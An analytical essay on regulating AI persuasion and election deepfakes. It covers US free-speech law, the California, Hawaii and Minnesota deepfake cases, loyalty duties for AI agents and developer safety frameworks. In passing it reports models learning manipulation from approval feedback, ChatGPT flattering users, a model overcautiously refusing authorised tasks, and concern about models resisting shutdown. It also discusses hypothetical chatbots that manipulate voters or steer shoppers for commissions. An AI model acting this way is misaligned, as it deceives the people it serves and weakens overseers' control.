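A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on faked videos of candidates is content-based because it does not cover faked videos of film stars. Courts uphold a content-based law only if it passes strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. If a state could protect voters by publishing correct information or enforcing an existing law, it must do that instead.

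False speech also gets a good deal of protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. Governments can still punish lies in a few traditional categories, such as defamation and fraud, but these usually require proof that the lie harmed somebody. The campaign's claim that the bus tax will lapse after a year doesn't damage anyone's reputation or defraud anyone of money, so a state would struggle to punish it. The usual defence of this protection is that punishing political lies would require officials to decide which claims are false, and those officials are often candidates themselves.

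Commercial speech, mainly advertising, gets less protection than political speech. The government can ban misleading adverts and require sellers to add plain factual information. A company whose shopping chatbot lied about when a subscription ends would therefore have no First Amendment defence, while a campaign whose chatbot lied about when a tax ends probably would. This difference is odd if the aim is to protect listeners' autonomy, especially since shoppers, unlike voters, can often get a refund. It makes more sense as a safeguard against government censorship, because a government has more to gain from silencing its critics than from silencing a shop.

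### Bans and disclosure duties

More than half of American states have laws on deepfakes in elections. A deepfake is a realistic but fake image, recording or video of a real person. Some states ban deepfakes for a period before a vote, and others allow them if they are labeled.

Minnesota has one of the strictest bans on election deepfakes. The law, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer knows or should know that it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A later amendment added other periods and made state or local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office. Texas bans political deepfakes for only 30 days before an election, according to PolitiFact.

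Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the media carried a disclaimer. The ban applied from February of each election year until the general election. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text shown.

All of these laws deal with one kind of deception, faking what a real person said or did, although people often discuss them as measures against manipulation. Most of the seven messages that the bus campaign sent our voter would be legal under them, including the appeal to loneliness, which depicts nobody. Some states' laws might cover a chatbot that posed as the mayor.

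### The California and Hawaii rulings

The leading cases began with a video that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "deep state puppet". Kohls labelled the video a parody. Elon Musk reposted it, and it got more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal and signed two bills that September. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

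The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute deceptive election content. In U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez struck it down. He accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the law went far beyond that interest:

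- It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate and left flattering ones alone, which favours one viewpoint over another.
- Harm only had to be "reasonably likely", and could include harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects".
- Anyone who received the content could sue, even if it hadn't harmed them.
- Parody needed a disclaimer so large that it would have filled the screen in many cases.

Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague for people to know what it prohibited.

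Judge Mendez thought California had options that would restrict speech less. It could rely on defamation and privacy law, pay for education about AI, or encourage fact-checking tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. California's expert replied that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, but Mendez held that the state hadn't proved the alternatives would fail.

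Judge Shanlyn Park used similar reasoning to strike down Hawaii's law in January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes her order at length. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state can't give up free speech to save money. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, praises the ruling for protecting satirists.

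Both judges relied heavily on counter-speech, the idea that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. This is reasonable for a video that millions of people can see and criticise, but much less convincing for a chatbot, because opponents can't answer private conversations or targeted adverts that they never see. A state defending a law on persuasive chatbots would have a better argument on this point than California or Hawaii had, though no court has heard it yet.

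California's second law, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million Californian users to respond to reports of deceptive content within 36 hours. During the 120 days before an election, they had to remove some of it within 72 hours, and they had to label other fakes. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reported that Mendez struck down this law as well. He based his decision on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops states from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. He therefore didn't decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

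Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, defends that decision in an appeal brief for some of the plaintiffs. It says Rumble, a site whose users upload 12,000 hours of video a day, would have had to know what at least 866 Californian candidates had and hadn't said. It also cites an expert who found that deepfakes generally affect people's beliefs no more than false text does. If that is right, it weakens the case for laws specifically about deepfakes, but not for laws about false claims in general.

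Section 230 may be less useful to companies that make chatbots, because it protects them from liability only for information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot generates its own answers.

### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled repost. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, refused to block the law while the case continued. The court found that Kohls had no standing because he hadn't shown that the law threatened him. He labels his videos as parody, so no reasonable person would take them for real, and they therefore aren't deepfakes under the statute. Franson had standing, but she had voted for the law and waited 16 months to sue.

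According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), one of the state's experts submitted a declaration arguing that free debate can't counteract deepfakes, but the declaration cited articles ChatGPT had invented. The trial judge excluded it.

X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued separately. Internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended, but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the ban. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to make that argument. The ban covers only people who intend to influence an election, and she described X as "agnostic" about why its users post deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X has since amended its complaint. Law360's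 *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution.

| Law and case | Ruling so far | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (*Kohls v. Bonta*) | Unconstitutional, August 2025 | California can't enforce it against the plaintiffs |
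| California AB 2655 (*Kohls v. Bonta*) | Section 230 overrides it, August 2025 | On appeal, apparently undecided; California has agreed not to enforce it against online services unless it wins |
| Hawaii Act 191 (*Babylon Bee v. Lopez*) | Unconstitutional, January 2026 | Permanently blocked |
| Minnesota's ban (*Kohls v. Ellison*) | No injunction, February 2026 | On hold for possible coordination with X's case |
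| Minnesota's ban (*X Corp. v. Ellison*) | No standing on Section 230, December 2025 | State seeks dismissal of the amended complaint |

Minnesota's ban was therefore in force during the 2026 midterms, though it is in some ways harsher than the laws that judges in California and Hawaii struck down. It has survived on questions about who may sue and when, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional. If Minnesota prosecuted somebody under it, that person would clearly have standing to challenge it, and the state would have to defend the law on its merits.

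### Federal agencies and federal override

No federal law requires campaigns to disclose that they used AI in an advert. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules on campaign money, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI. It said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban stops a candidate or a candidate's staff from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, but it doesn't cover independent groups, which pay for many attack adverts. The FEC lost its quorum in spring 2025, which left it unable to make rules or penalise anyone until new commissioners arrived.

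The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, has been tougher on calls. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent first. It later fined the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million. The ruling covers voices, so it wouldn't by itself affect a campaign chatbot that sends texts. The FCC also proposed making broadcasters announce when a political advert contains AI-generated material, but it doesn't appear to have adopted the rule. Brendan Carr, who opposed the proposal, became FCC chairman in January 2025.

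The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs an act of Congress, a valid agency rule or a court ruling.

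In September 2026, however, a judge refused to block another Minnesota law, which bans sexually explicit AI deepfakes, although the Justice Department had supported the challenge by Musk's company SpaceXAI (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). A discussion on MPR News (2026) had suggested that such a law is easier to defend than California's because it doesn't regulate political speech.

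### The 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first large test of these rules, and most AI adverts ran without labels. By one count, campaigns and outside groups spent about $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Nieman Lab, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, 2026). By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose the use of AI (Fortune, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

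The 70% figure shows that few campaigns label AI content when they don't have to, but not that most of these advertisers broke the law. Many states have no disclosure rule, and some advertisers had used AI only to replace stock footage, which few election laws cover. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) found that some campaigns disclosed AI content voluntarily, and that Democrats wanted to make disclosure compulsory if they retook Congress. A federal law would face the same First Amendment objections as Hawaii's.

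The best-known fake was a video of Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, delivering a monologue he never gave. Texas's ban could apply to a video like that only in the last 30 days of a campaign. PolitiFact found AI adverts about Talarico months before that period, and by late June adverts from one group, Citizens for Sanity, had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would already have happened by the time the ban applied. A longer ban would cover these earlier adverts, but it would also restrict more speech and be harder to defend in court.

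Stricter labelling might not have changed much either, because labels that disclose only the use of AI do little to reduce persuasion. *AI regulations do little to change what people see* (Jackson, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the rules in Michigan and other states. A label would be more useful on the fake monologue, as it would have been on the invented life stories on Reddit.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

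Kohls's video was plainly his own speech, because he chose what the fake Harris would say. It is harder to say whose speech it is when a chatbot writes a reply that no person reads before it is sent.

A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, but several people might claim rights in what it writes. The bus campaign could say that its chatbot speaks for it, as a volunteer would. A developer could say that it expresses its own views through how it trains a model. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept a version of the developer's claim. They add that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes and to use it to produce their own speech.

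Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's output isn't its developer's speech, because the developer doesn't intend to communicate any particular output and often couldn't predict it. This seems persuasive for an assistant that favours the bus tax through an accident of training, but less so for the campaign's chatbot, which has instructions to argue for a position. The campaign could still claim protection for messages it hasn't read, as a newspaper owner can for an unread editorial.

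Courts have barely begun to decide whether AI output is protected speech. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion app, after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that the app's output was speech. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. Developers may also hesitate to claim every answer as their own speech, because that would make it harder to deny responsibility when an answer defames someone.

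### What listeners are owed

The right to receive information could protect chatbot output even if nobody counts as the speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The law violated the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign governments that sent it had essentially no such rights. By the same reasoning, a voter could object if her state stopped an AI assistant from telling her which candidate agrees with her.

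Helen Norton argues in *Manipulation and the First Amendment* (2021) that listeners' interests can also support regulation, using a definition of manipulation close to that of Susser and colleagues. Courts protect commercial speech largely because it informs consumers, so they let governments ban misleading adverts. Norton argues that manipulative adverts similarly fail to serve listeners' interests, and that governments should be able to restrict them too. A companion app that manipulated a lonely man into taking out a loan would then have no more protection than a false advert.

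Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue the opposite, that the listener's interest protects what chatbots write. Their view has the advantage of letting adults decide for themselves what to read. But it doesn't help the campaign much with the appeal to loneliness, because the voter's interest in hearing an argument gives the campaign little right to hide how it picked that argument.

A more serious objection to Norton's proposal is that "manipulative" is harder to define than "misleading". Mendez found even "electoral prospects" too vague, and a judge could reasonably ask which of the philosophers' definitions a ban on manipulation would use. In politics, the officials enforcing such a ban would also have to decide which appeals to fear or belonging were improper, and a governor could sincerely call his opponent's adverts manipulative. Norton's argument is therefore much stronger for a shopping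 or companion chatbot than for the bus campaign's chatbot.

### Rules that could survive

Rules against lies about how to vote would be the safest under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures, and Mendez suggested limiting AB 2839 to false statements about things like the time and place of voting. Officials can check these claims without taking a political side. Mendez also suggested allowing only candidates actually harmed by a fake to sue over it, as in defamation law. Talarico might be able to use such a law, but it would not help voters who were misled by the fake.

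Rules against unwanted contact also have a good chance of being upheld if they apply regardless of what the message says. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail. A similar law could stop the chatbot's nightly requests once our voter had told it to leave her alone.

The legality of disclosure rules is less certain. The Supreme Court upheld a duty to name the sponsors of election adverts in *Citizens United* (2010), so a short notice saying who pays for a campaign's chatbot would probably be lawful. But Mendez refused to treat AI labels on satire the same way, and McIntyre's case protects people who campaign on their own from having to identify themselves. Evidence that a notice revealing a chatbot's aim can halve persuasion supports requiring one, but a campaign would cite the same evidence to show how heavily the notice burdens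 its speech.

Laws requiring disclosures about a product seem easier to defend. California requires AI companies to reveal what is in their training data, and a district court refused a request from Musk's company xAI to block the law. xAI has appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

A rule on personal data could deal with the appeal to loneliness more directly, but copying the EU's regulation would be risky because that regulation singles out political advertising. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing, partly because others could still use the same records. A general ban on searching people's private chats for their weaknesses would be safer because it would apply equally to campaigns, lenders and shops.

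European courts would treat most of these rules more leniently, because they weigh a restriction's benefits against its harm to free speech. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political adverts on television and radio, which an American court would almost certainly have struck down. Balancing lets a court consider how much a rule protects voters without first requiring the government to rule out every milder alternative, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict.

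## Proposed rights, duties and developers' own rules

New rules on AI persuasion are easier to defend when the persuader is selling something, so most proposals that go beyond existing law start with commerce. Suppose our voter's dishwasher breaks and she asks her AI assistant to recommend a reliable one. It suggests a €600 machine. Everything it tells her is true, but it doesn't mention an equally reliable machine at €450. The company behind the assistant earns €60 if she buys the first and nothing if she buys the second.

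Companies already have similar incentives. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, sellers paid it a fee on each sale, though it promised that the fee wouldn't affect which products ChatGPT suggested. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes Google's Universal Cart, a shopping hub released with updates to a system that lets AI agents complete purchases by themselves. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping draws on a customer's whole shopping history. According to the Stanford University policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), Amazon doesn't tell customers whether its recommendations put their interests, its profit margins or its advertisers first.

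### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein wants the law to recognise a right not to be manipulated. He thinks the moral right can be broad, but the legal right should cover only the worst cases. *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025) describes these as cases in which people don't clearly see that they are committing themselves to certain terms, and wouldn't have accepted the terms if they had understood them. He would ban hidden fees and stop companies from billing people under terms they never actively agreed to, unless they would clearly have agreed. He compares manipulation at its worst to theft, because it takes people's money and attention without their consent.

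In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) admits that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad, and recommends starting with bans on particular practices. In his book *Manipulation*, he offers two quite different definitions and doubts that any single one could cover everything. He can accept approximate definitions because bans on particular practices only require them to pick out a set of important cases. For example, a regulator enforcing a ban on hidden renewal terms has to look at how the seller displayed the term, but doesn't have to decide whether nagging is manipulation.

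Sunstein expects the right to grow as the right to privacy did. When Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed that right in 1890, they weren't entirely clear about what it contained, and others worked out the details later. Consumer regulators would probably do most of the enforcing at first. His examples include a 2024 American rule that requires internet providers to show their prices and speeds on a standard label.

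The economist Tyler Cowen raised the best objection in Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025): hiding a term from a buyer is already fraud. Sunstein replied that it is only "almost like fraud", because the buyer can still find the term. He is right that fraud law leaves a small gap, but EU consumer law already covers much of it by banning misleading omissions.

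The dishwasher example shows how narrow the legal right would be. Our voter saw the price and agreed to pay it. She didn't see the commission or the cheaper machine, but neither is a term of the sale. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) warns that self-interested companies could use AI systems that help people choose products to exploit customers' biases or lack of information, and he calls for legal safeguards. A later version of the right might therefore cover commissions. It would probably not do much about the bus campaign, because Sunstein urges lawmakers to be cautious about applying the right to politics.

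### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. They must not, for example, recommend a settlement in return for payment from the other side. TeachPrivacy's *AI companies should have information fiduciary duties* endorses a comparison by the law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) noted that assistants such as Alexa and Siri may seem to serve their users, while many AI systems have built-in conflicts of interest. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants designers of conversational AI to adopt the fiduciary standard as a design principle too.

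Genasci Smith and colleagues have worked out a legal version. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy an AI agent, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's choices
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests
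- use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else
- get her consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones

The second obligation would forbid the dishwasher recommendation even if the assistant had disclosed the commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure isn't enough, because a user may never see the options that the agent rejected. The third obligation would not require proof of harm, which is difficult to establish under the EU's ban on manipulative AI. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, and the same would be true of a company that searched an agent's records for signs that a user was lonely.

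But the proposal might not apply to our voter. It covers an agent only when the agent acts on a user's behalf with authority she has delegated, so an assistant that recommends a dishwasher and leaves her to buy it may not qualify. The duty would also start in sectors such as healthcare and finance, neither of which covers dishwashers.

Private lawsuits would enforce the duty poorly. Our voter doesn't know about the cheaper machine, and few people would sue over €150 anyway. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to impose the duty and to make companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would ban agents from conduct that benefits them at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft that August.

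Lawyers disagree about whether a new statute is necessary. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose the duty on their own, because traditional agency law applies only when a person directly controls whoever acts for her. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that existing duties can apply, depending on how a company designs and markets its system and how much users rely on it. On this view, the system's own words can help create the duty, so a company would be in a weaker legal position if its assistant told a voter it was on her side.

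The hardest objection is that nobody can say whose loyalty is at stake. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, toolmakers and users all shape what an agent does, whereas the law assumes one agent serving one principal. *Agents Aren't Agents* also warns against overstating how loyal such systems can be. For commissions, a fairly good answer is to put the duty on whoever takes the money. That works less well for a slant that comes from training data and benefits no one in particular.

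It is also hard to say what loyalty requires when a question involves values. In the dishwasher example, which Greenwood also uses in *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, a loyal agent can simply compare machines by the buyer's own criteria. If our voter asks about the bus tax, loyalty might mean helping her apply her existing values, or telling her that she has overlooked something important. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* has tried to test agents for loyalty in 47 scenarios. One problem it found was an overcautious model that refused tasks the user had authorised. Its makers acknowledge that the results describe only those scenarios.

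### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the American law professor Skladany proposes stopping models from learning how to manipulate. He would prohibit developers from training models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, including work on framing, loss aversion, anchoring, herd behaviour and other patterns that a persuader can exploit. He calls such limits "datarails" and argues that filtering data before training is simpler than anticipating every harmful thing a finished model might write.

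Skladany would require developers to document what they had excluded and give inspectors a random sample of their training data. Governments could also try to trick models into revealing forbidden knowledge, and pay outside hackers who succeeded. Skladany would allow exceptions for specialised medical and educational systems, and hopes for an international treaty.

Filtering on this scale is technically possible. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reports that the Deep Ignorance project removed dangerous information from training data. Stella Biderman, one of the project's researchers, says the work helps disprove the industry's claim that its datasets are too vast for anyone to scrutinise.

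But instructions for making a biological weapon appear in relatively few documents, while examples of people exploiting one another's weaknesses appear throughout novels, sales letters, memoirs and political speeches. A model can learn from these how guilt affects people without reading any neuroscience. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate from the feedback itself. Skladany accepts that AI might work out human weaknesses from ordinary communication, but argues that this doesn't justify doing nothing. That argument would be good if the ban did little harm, but an assistant that knew nothing about anchoring couldn't warn our voter that a €900 machine at the top of a list makes the €600 one look cheap.

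Skladany also cites China's success in removing discussion of the Tiananmen Square protests from its internet as evidence that such filtering can work. But the example also shows that a government able to decide what models may not learn could use that power to protect itself. And the ban wouldn't affect the dishwasher recommendation, because an assistant doesn't need to know psychology to list the machine that earns a commission first.

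### Testing models before release

Governments could instead require developers to test how well a model manipulates people before releasing it, and to hold back or modify any model that is too manipulative. An agency such as the EU's AI Office could enforce the rule, with help from government testers like the UK AI Security Institute. Regulators could then act before harm occurs, rather than having to prove afterwards that a model swayed an election or caused a suicide.

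One objection is that existing tests can't reliably distinguish manipulation from good arguments. A more practical one is that the model a government tests may differ from the one people encounter. Anyone who downloads an open model can use extra training or a new prompt to make it more persuasive after it has passed the test.

The dishwasher assistant would probably pass as well, because the incentive comes from a commercial agreement that its company may sign months after the test. Testing the finished product would work better. An auditor could repeatedly send it the same thousand requests, attaching the commission to a different dishwasher each time. If the recommendations shifted towards whichever dishwasher carried the commission, the company would have little defence. This is a simpler version of the comparison Klenk suggests, because only the commission changes and the auditor needn't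 decide what an ideal answer would look like.

| Proposal | Likely enforcer | Would it stop the dishwasher recommendation? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right not to be manipulated | Consumer regulators | Not in its first, narrow form | Adds little to existing consumer law |
| Duty of loyalty | FTC and courts | Yes, if the assistant counts as her agent | Many companies shape one assistant |
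| Limits on training data | Inspectors and paid hackers | No | Models can learn the same things elsewhere |
| Testing the model | AI Office or a similar body | No | Others can change the model afterwards |
| Testing the product | The same, with access to commercial data | Yes | Needs the company's cooperation or a legal power |

### The EU code of practice

Developers have already accepted some testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss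 of control over AI.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code highlights long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but requires neither, so a chatbot that openly wore down a million voters could count. Because the code is about risks to society that come from a model's advanced capabilities, biased advice about dishwashers almost certainly wouldn't count, however many people received it.

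Each company sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company must keep detailed descriptions of its tests and give them to the AI Office on request. The public may get only a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Companies must also report serious incidents within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or fifteen if it was involved in serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. These rules could apply when a companion app encourages a user to kill themselves. They are much less suited to an assistant that slants millions of answers slightly, because there may be no single incident to report.

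### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported this change and a new concern about models that resist being switched off. The rules use "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected as a result (Google DeepMind, 2025).

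Google DeepMind (2026) calls its threshold exploratory. The terms "substantially", "high-stakes" and "severe" each need a number before anyone can test for them, so the company's testers have to decide for themselves when a model's results are bad enough to reach the threshold.

Google DeepMind released version 3.1, the current text of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this version is the only update the company released without a press release. Version 3.1 introduces a lower set of thresholds for significant risks, but not for manipulation, which still has only the critical level.

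Google may release even a model that reaches the critical level if it decides that its precautions have made the remaining risk acceptable. In deciding, it may consider whether rival models have similar abilities and few safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. This reasoning has some logic, but it means that one careless company makes it easier for others to justify a release.

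The threshold also covers only misuse, which the framework defines as harm by "threat actors". Google earns most of its money from advertising. If its assistant favoured products that earned Google a commission, this part of the framework wouldn't apply, because no outside attacker would be involved.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped the category. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Version 2 among twelve such policies from AI developers.

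The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, ban on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

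This is a defensible reading of the evidence. Persuasive effects fade, they seem modest outside experiments, and the harm from a swayed election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. But the decision replaced a check before release with one that works only after somebody has misused the model and OpenAI has noticed. In *AI Companion Piece*, Zvi argues that persuasion belongs in these frameworks, starting from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that appeared a few months after OpenAI's decision. OpenAI signed the EU code, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation, though it doesn't have to share most of the results with anyone but regulators.

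### Usage policies and model guidelines

Developers set out what customers may do with a model in usage policies. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad rule until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. Google's policy of December 2024 bans misleading claims about democratic processes, but not campaigning itself.

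The three companies' rules would therefore treat the bus campaign differently. OpenAI's rule prohibits all seven of the campaign's messages, including the accurate figures. Anthropic's probably permits the figures and the story about the hospital cleaner, but not the appeal to loneliness. Google's might prohibit only the false claim that the tax will lapse. OpenAI's rule is the easiest to apply, but it also blocks the most honest uses, and a campaign can avoid it by downloading an open model.

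Model guidelines describe how a developer wants its model to behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should not steer users through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. It also should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. An assistant that followed these instructions would mention the €450 dishwasher. The ban on selective emphasis is unusual because most philosophical definitions do not settle whether accurate but one-sided information counts as manipulation.

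Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a test, the constitution says that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling her how it is influencing her. This test would identify the dishwasher recommendation as manipulation, but not the nightly requests, which are made openly. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses but can't order it to manipulate customers against their own interests.

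Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's training made ChatGPT flatter people even though the company didn't want it to.

### Can anyone hold the companies to their rules?

A voluntary rule is more useful if its terms are clear enough to test and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. If the company makes money from what the rule forbids, it has a reason not to look too closely for violations.

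| Rule | Clear enough to test? | Can outsiders check? | Does the company profit from breaking it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code on manipulation | Partly, since companies set their own criteria | The AI Office can; the public sees summaries at most | Seldom |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Not yet | Hardly | Only by releasing a model sooner |
| OpenAI's ban on campaigning | Yes | Partly | Yes, from campaigns' subscriptions |
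| Anthropic's ban on targeting voters | Mostly | Partly | Yes, in the same way |
| Guidelines against manipulating users | Partly | Partly, by talking to the model | Yes, if manipulation brings sales or longer use |
| OpenAI's promise that adverts don't change answers | Yes | Hardly | Yes |

The rules against political misuse cost the companies relatively little, since campaigns are a small part of their business. Outsiders can only partly check whether the companies enforce these rules. A journalist can ask ChatGPT to write a campaign leaflet and see whether it refuses, but can't see which accounts are used to write leaflets every day or whether OpenAI closes them.

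OpenAI's promise about adverts is clear, and the test with a thousand requests would show whether the company keeps it, but outsiders can't run that test because they can't switch the advertising on and off. A company that depends on advertisers also has a growing incentive to let adverts influence its answers. Of all these rules, this one would benefit most from an independent audit. A regulator would need the power to demand a controlled comparison, which the company's engineers could probably run in a day.

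A company can also remove one incentive to manipulate users. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers. This policy addresses commissions from advertisers, but any company that sells subscriptions still gains when people feel they can't do without its assistant.

Published promises have some legal force in the United States because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that its AI cases in 2024 concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do. The FTC could bring a similar case against a company that promised impartial recommendations from its assistant but sold placement in them. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue, which is a good reason to make the most important of these promises compulsory.
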